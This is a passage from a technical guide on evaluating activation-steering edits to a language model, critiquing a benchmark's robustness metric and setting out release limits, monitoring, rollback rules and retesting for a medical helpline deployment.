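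| Qwen2.5 7B | Difference of averages | 0.62 to 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ITI | 0.62 to 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% |
| Gemma 7B | Difference of averages | 0.42 to 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | ITI | 0.42 to 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% |

No combination passed the first gate. The Llama models ended above 0.70 but gained too little, while Gemma gained enough but started so low that it finished below 0.70. The difference of averages passed the skills gate in all four models, and ITI failed it in all four. Two other methods, both based on the main directions of variation in the activations, weren't tested in every condition. One of them cut Llama 2 7B's reading comprehension by an average of 20 points across eight steering goals.

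The only pass for robustness is less impressive than it looks. With Gemma, the difference-of-averages method's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so it kept 83 percent and passed. With the smaller Llama, its score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so it kept 66 percent. Both final scores are close to chance, which is 0.5 because each question has two options. The rule requires a method to keep 80 percent of its score, which favors methods that had little control to begin with. Any method that starts below 0.625 can drop to 0.5 and still pass.

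The Base64 condition caused most of the failures, and scores there also fell to about 0.5, which is what a model would score if it couldn't decode the question. Ding and colleagues don't report how the unsteered models did under the altered conditions, so we can't tell whether the steering was brittle or the model didn't understand the text. The refusal accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each test had 50 questions and a margin of error of about 12 points. That makes them unreliable for a gate that depends on a 5-point gain. The calibration rule also picks whichever strength gives the most control, so a weaker setting might have preserved more of ITI's general accuracy.

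The design is still worth copying, especially the decision to judge a method by its worst condition. ITI on the larger Llama kept 98 percent of its probability on average but only 65 percent in the worst case. The helpline can avoid the weakness in the robustness score by measuring how much of the *gain* survives:

$$\text{gain kept} = \frac{\text{steered}_{\text{altered}} - \text{unsteered}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{steered}_{\text{ordinary}} - \text{unsteered}_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

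Suppose steering raises reassurance from 2.6 to 3.7 on ordinary messages, but only from 2.4 to 2.9 on badly misspelled ones. The steered score on misspelled messages is 78 percent of the score on ordinary ones, which nearly satisfies the benchmark's rule, but the gain from steering falls by more than half, from 1.1 to 0.5. For the helpline, losing a warning is more serious than losing this gain because it can put people in danger, so the tolerances in the specification must hold in every altered condition, regardless of the reassurance score.

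### Terms of release

Passing these checks shows that the edit set is acceptable, but a carefully written instruction may do just as well in the same tests. If both meet the specification, the instruction is the better choice, because the manager can reword it without searching for features again. Steering might still be better if its effect holds up late in a long conversation, when a caller has asked five times to be told that everything is fine. The helpline can test this by giving both versions the same long conversations.

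If steering does perform best, its release should cover only what the tests covered: messages that express worry about a symptom, in the languages tested, with the edit switched off for emergencies. The error rates of the component that decides when to apply the edit should be measured separately. Applying the edit when someone asks about opening hours is a nuisance, but applying it when a caller has chest pain is the failure that the specification is meant to prevent, so doubtful cases should go to the unsteered model.

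#### Monitoring

Monitoring can detect mistakes and trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Simple random sampling is a sound start. If a fault affects 1 percent of replies, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen replies a day has a 95 percent chance of seeing it within three days.

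Random sampling is poor at finding faults in rare situations. If one message in 50 is an emergency, a daily sample of 100 contains about two, and reviewing 300 emergencies would take 150 days. The helpline should therefore pick out messages that mention dangerous symptoms and review most of those replies. It should also log whether the edit was active for each reply, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the edit caused a bad answer or the model would have given it anyway. With the log, an engineer can rerun the same message several times with the edit on and off.

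#### Rollback

The helpline should decide before release what will make it switch the edit off, when nobody has a reason to argue for keeping it:

- One reply that omits ambulance advice while the edit is active switches it off everywhere until someone has found the cause.
- Three cases of false comfort in any 300 reviewed replies switch it off for new conversations and start a repeat of the specification test.
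- If the component that decides when to apply the edit stops working, the default is the unsteered model.

Switching the edit off doesn't remove the steered replies from open conversations, where they can still influence the model. Those conversations should be restarted without those replies or handed to a person. Someone also has to use the log to find and contact callers who may have been falsely reassured.

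#### Retesting after a change

The approval applies to one exact configuration: the model version, the layer, the features and their values, the tokens steered, the rule for when the edit applies, and the standing instructions. A steering direction is a list of numbers that is meaningful only for particular weights. After a model update, the same numbers may represent something different, and the effect could change even if the replies stay fluent.

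If the model's weights change, the edit set must therefore go back to the first check, with new label tests and a new strength sweep. Changing the standing instructions leaves the directions valid but can alter what they do, so it requires rerunning the specification test and the altered conditions. Adding Spanish requires running the tests in Spanish. If an outside company hosts the model, the helpline should insist on a fixed version and run a small set of messages every night, with random sampling turned off, to detect unannounced changes.
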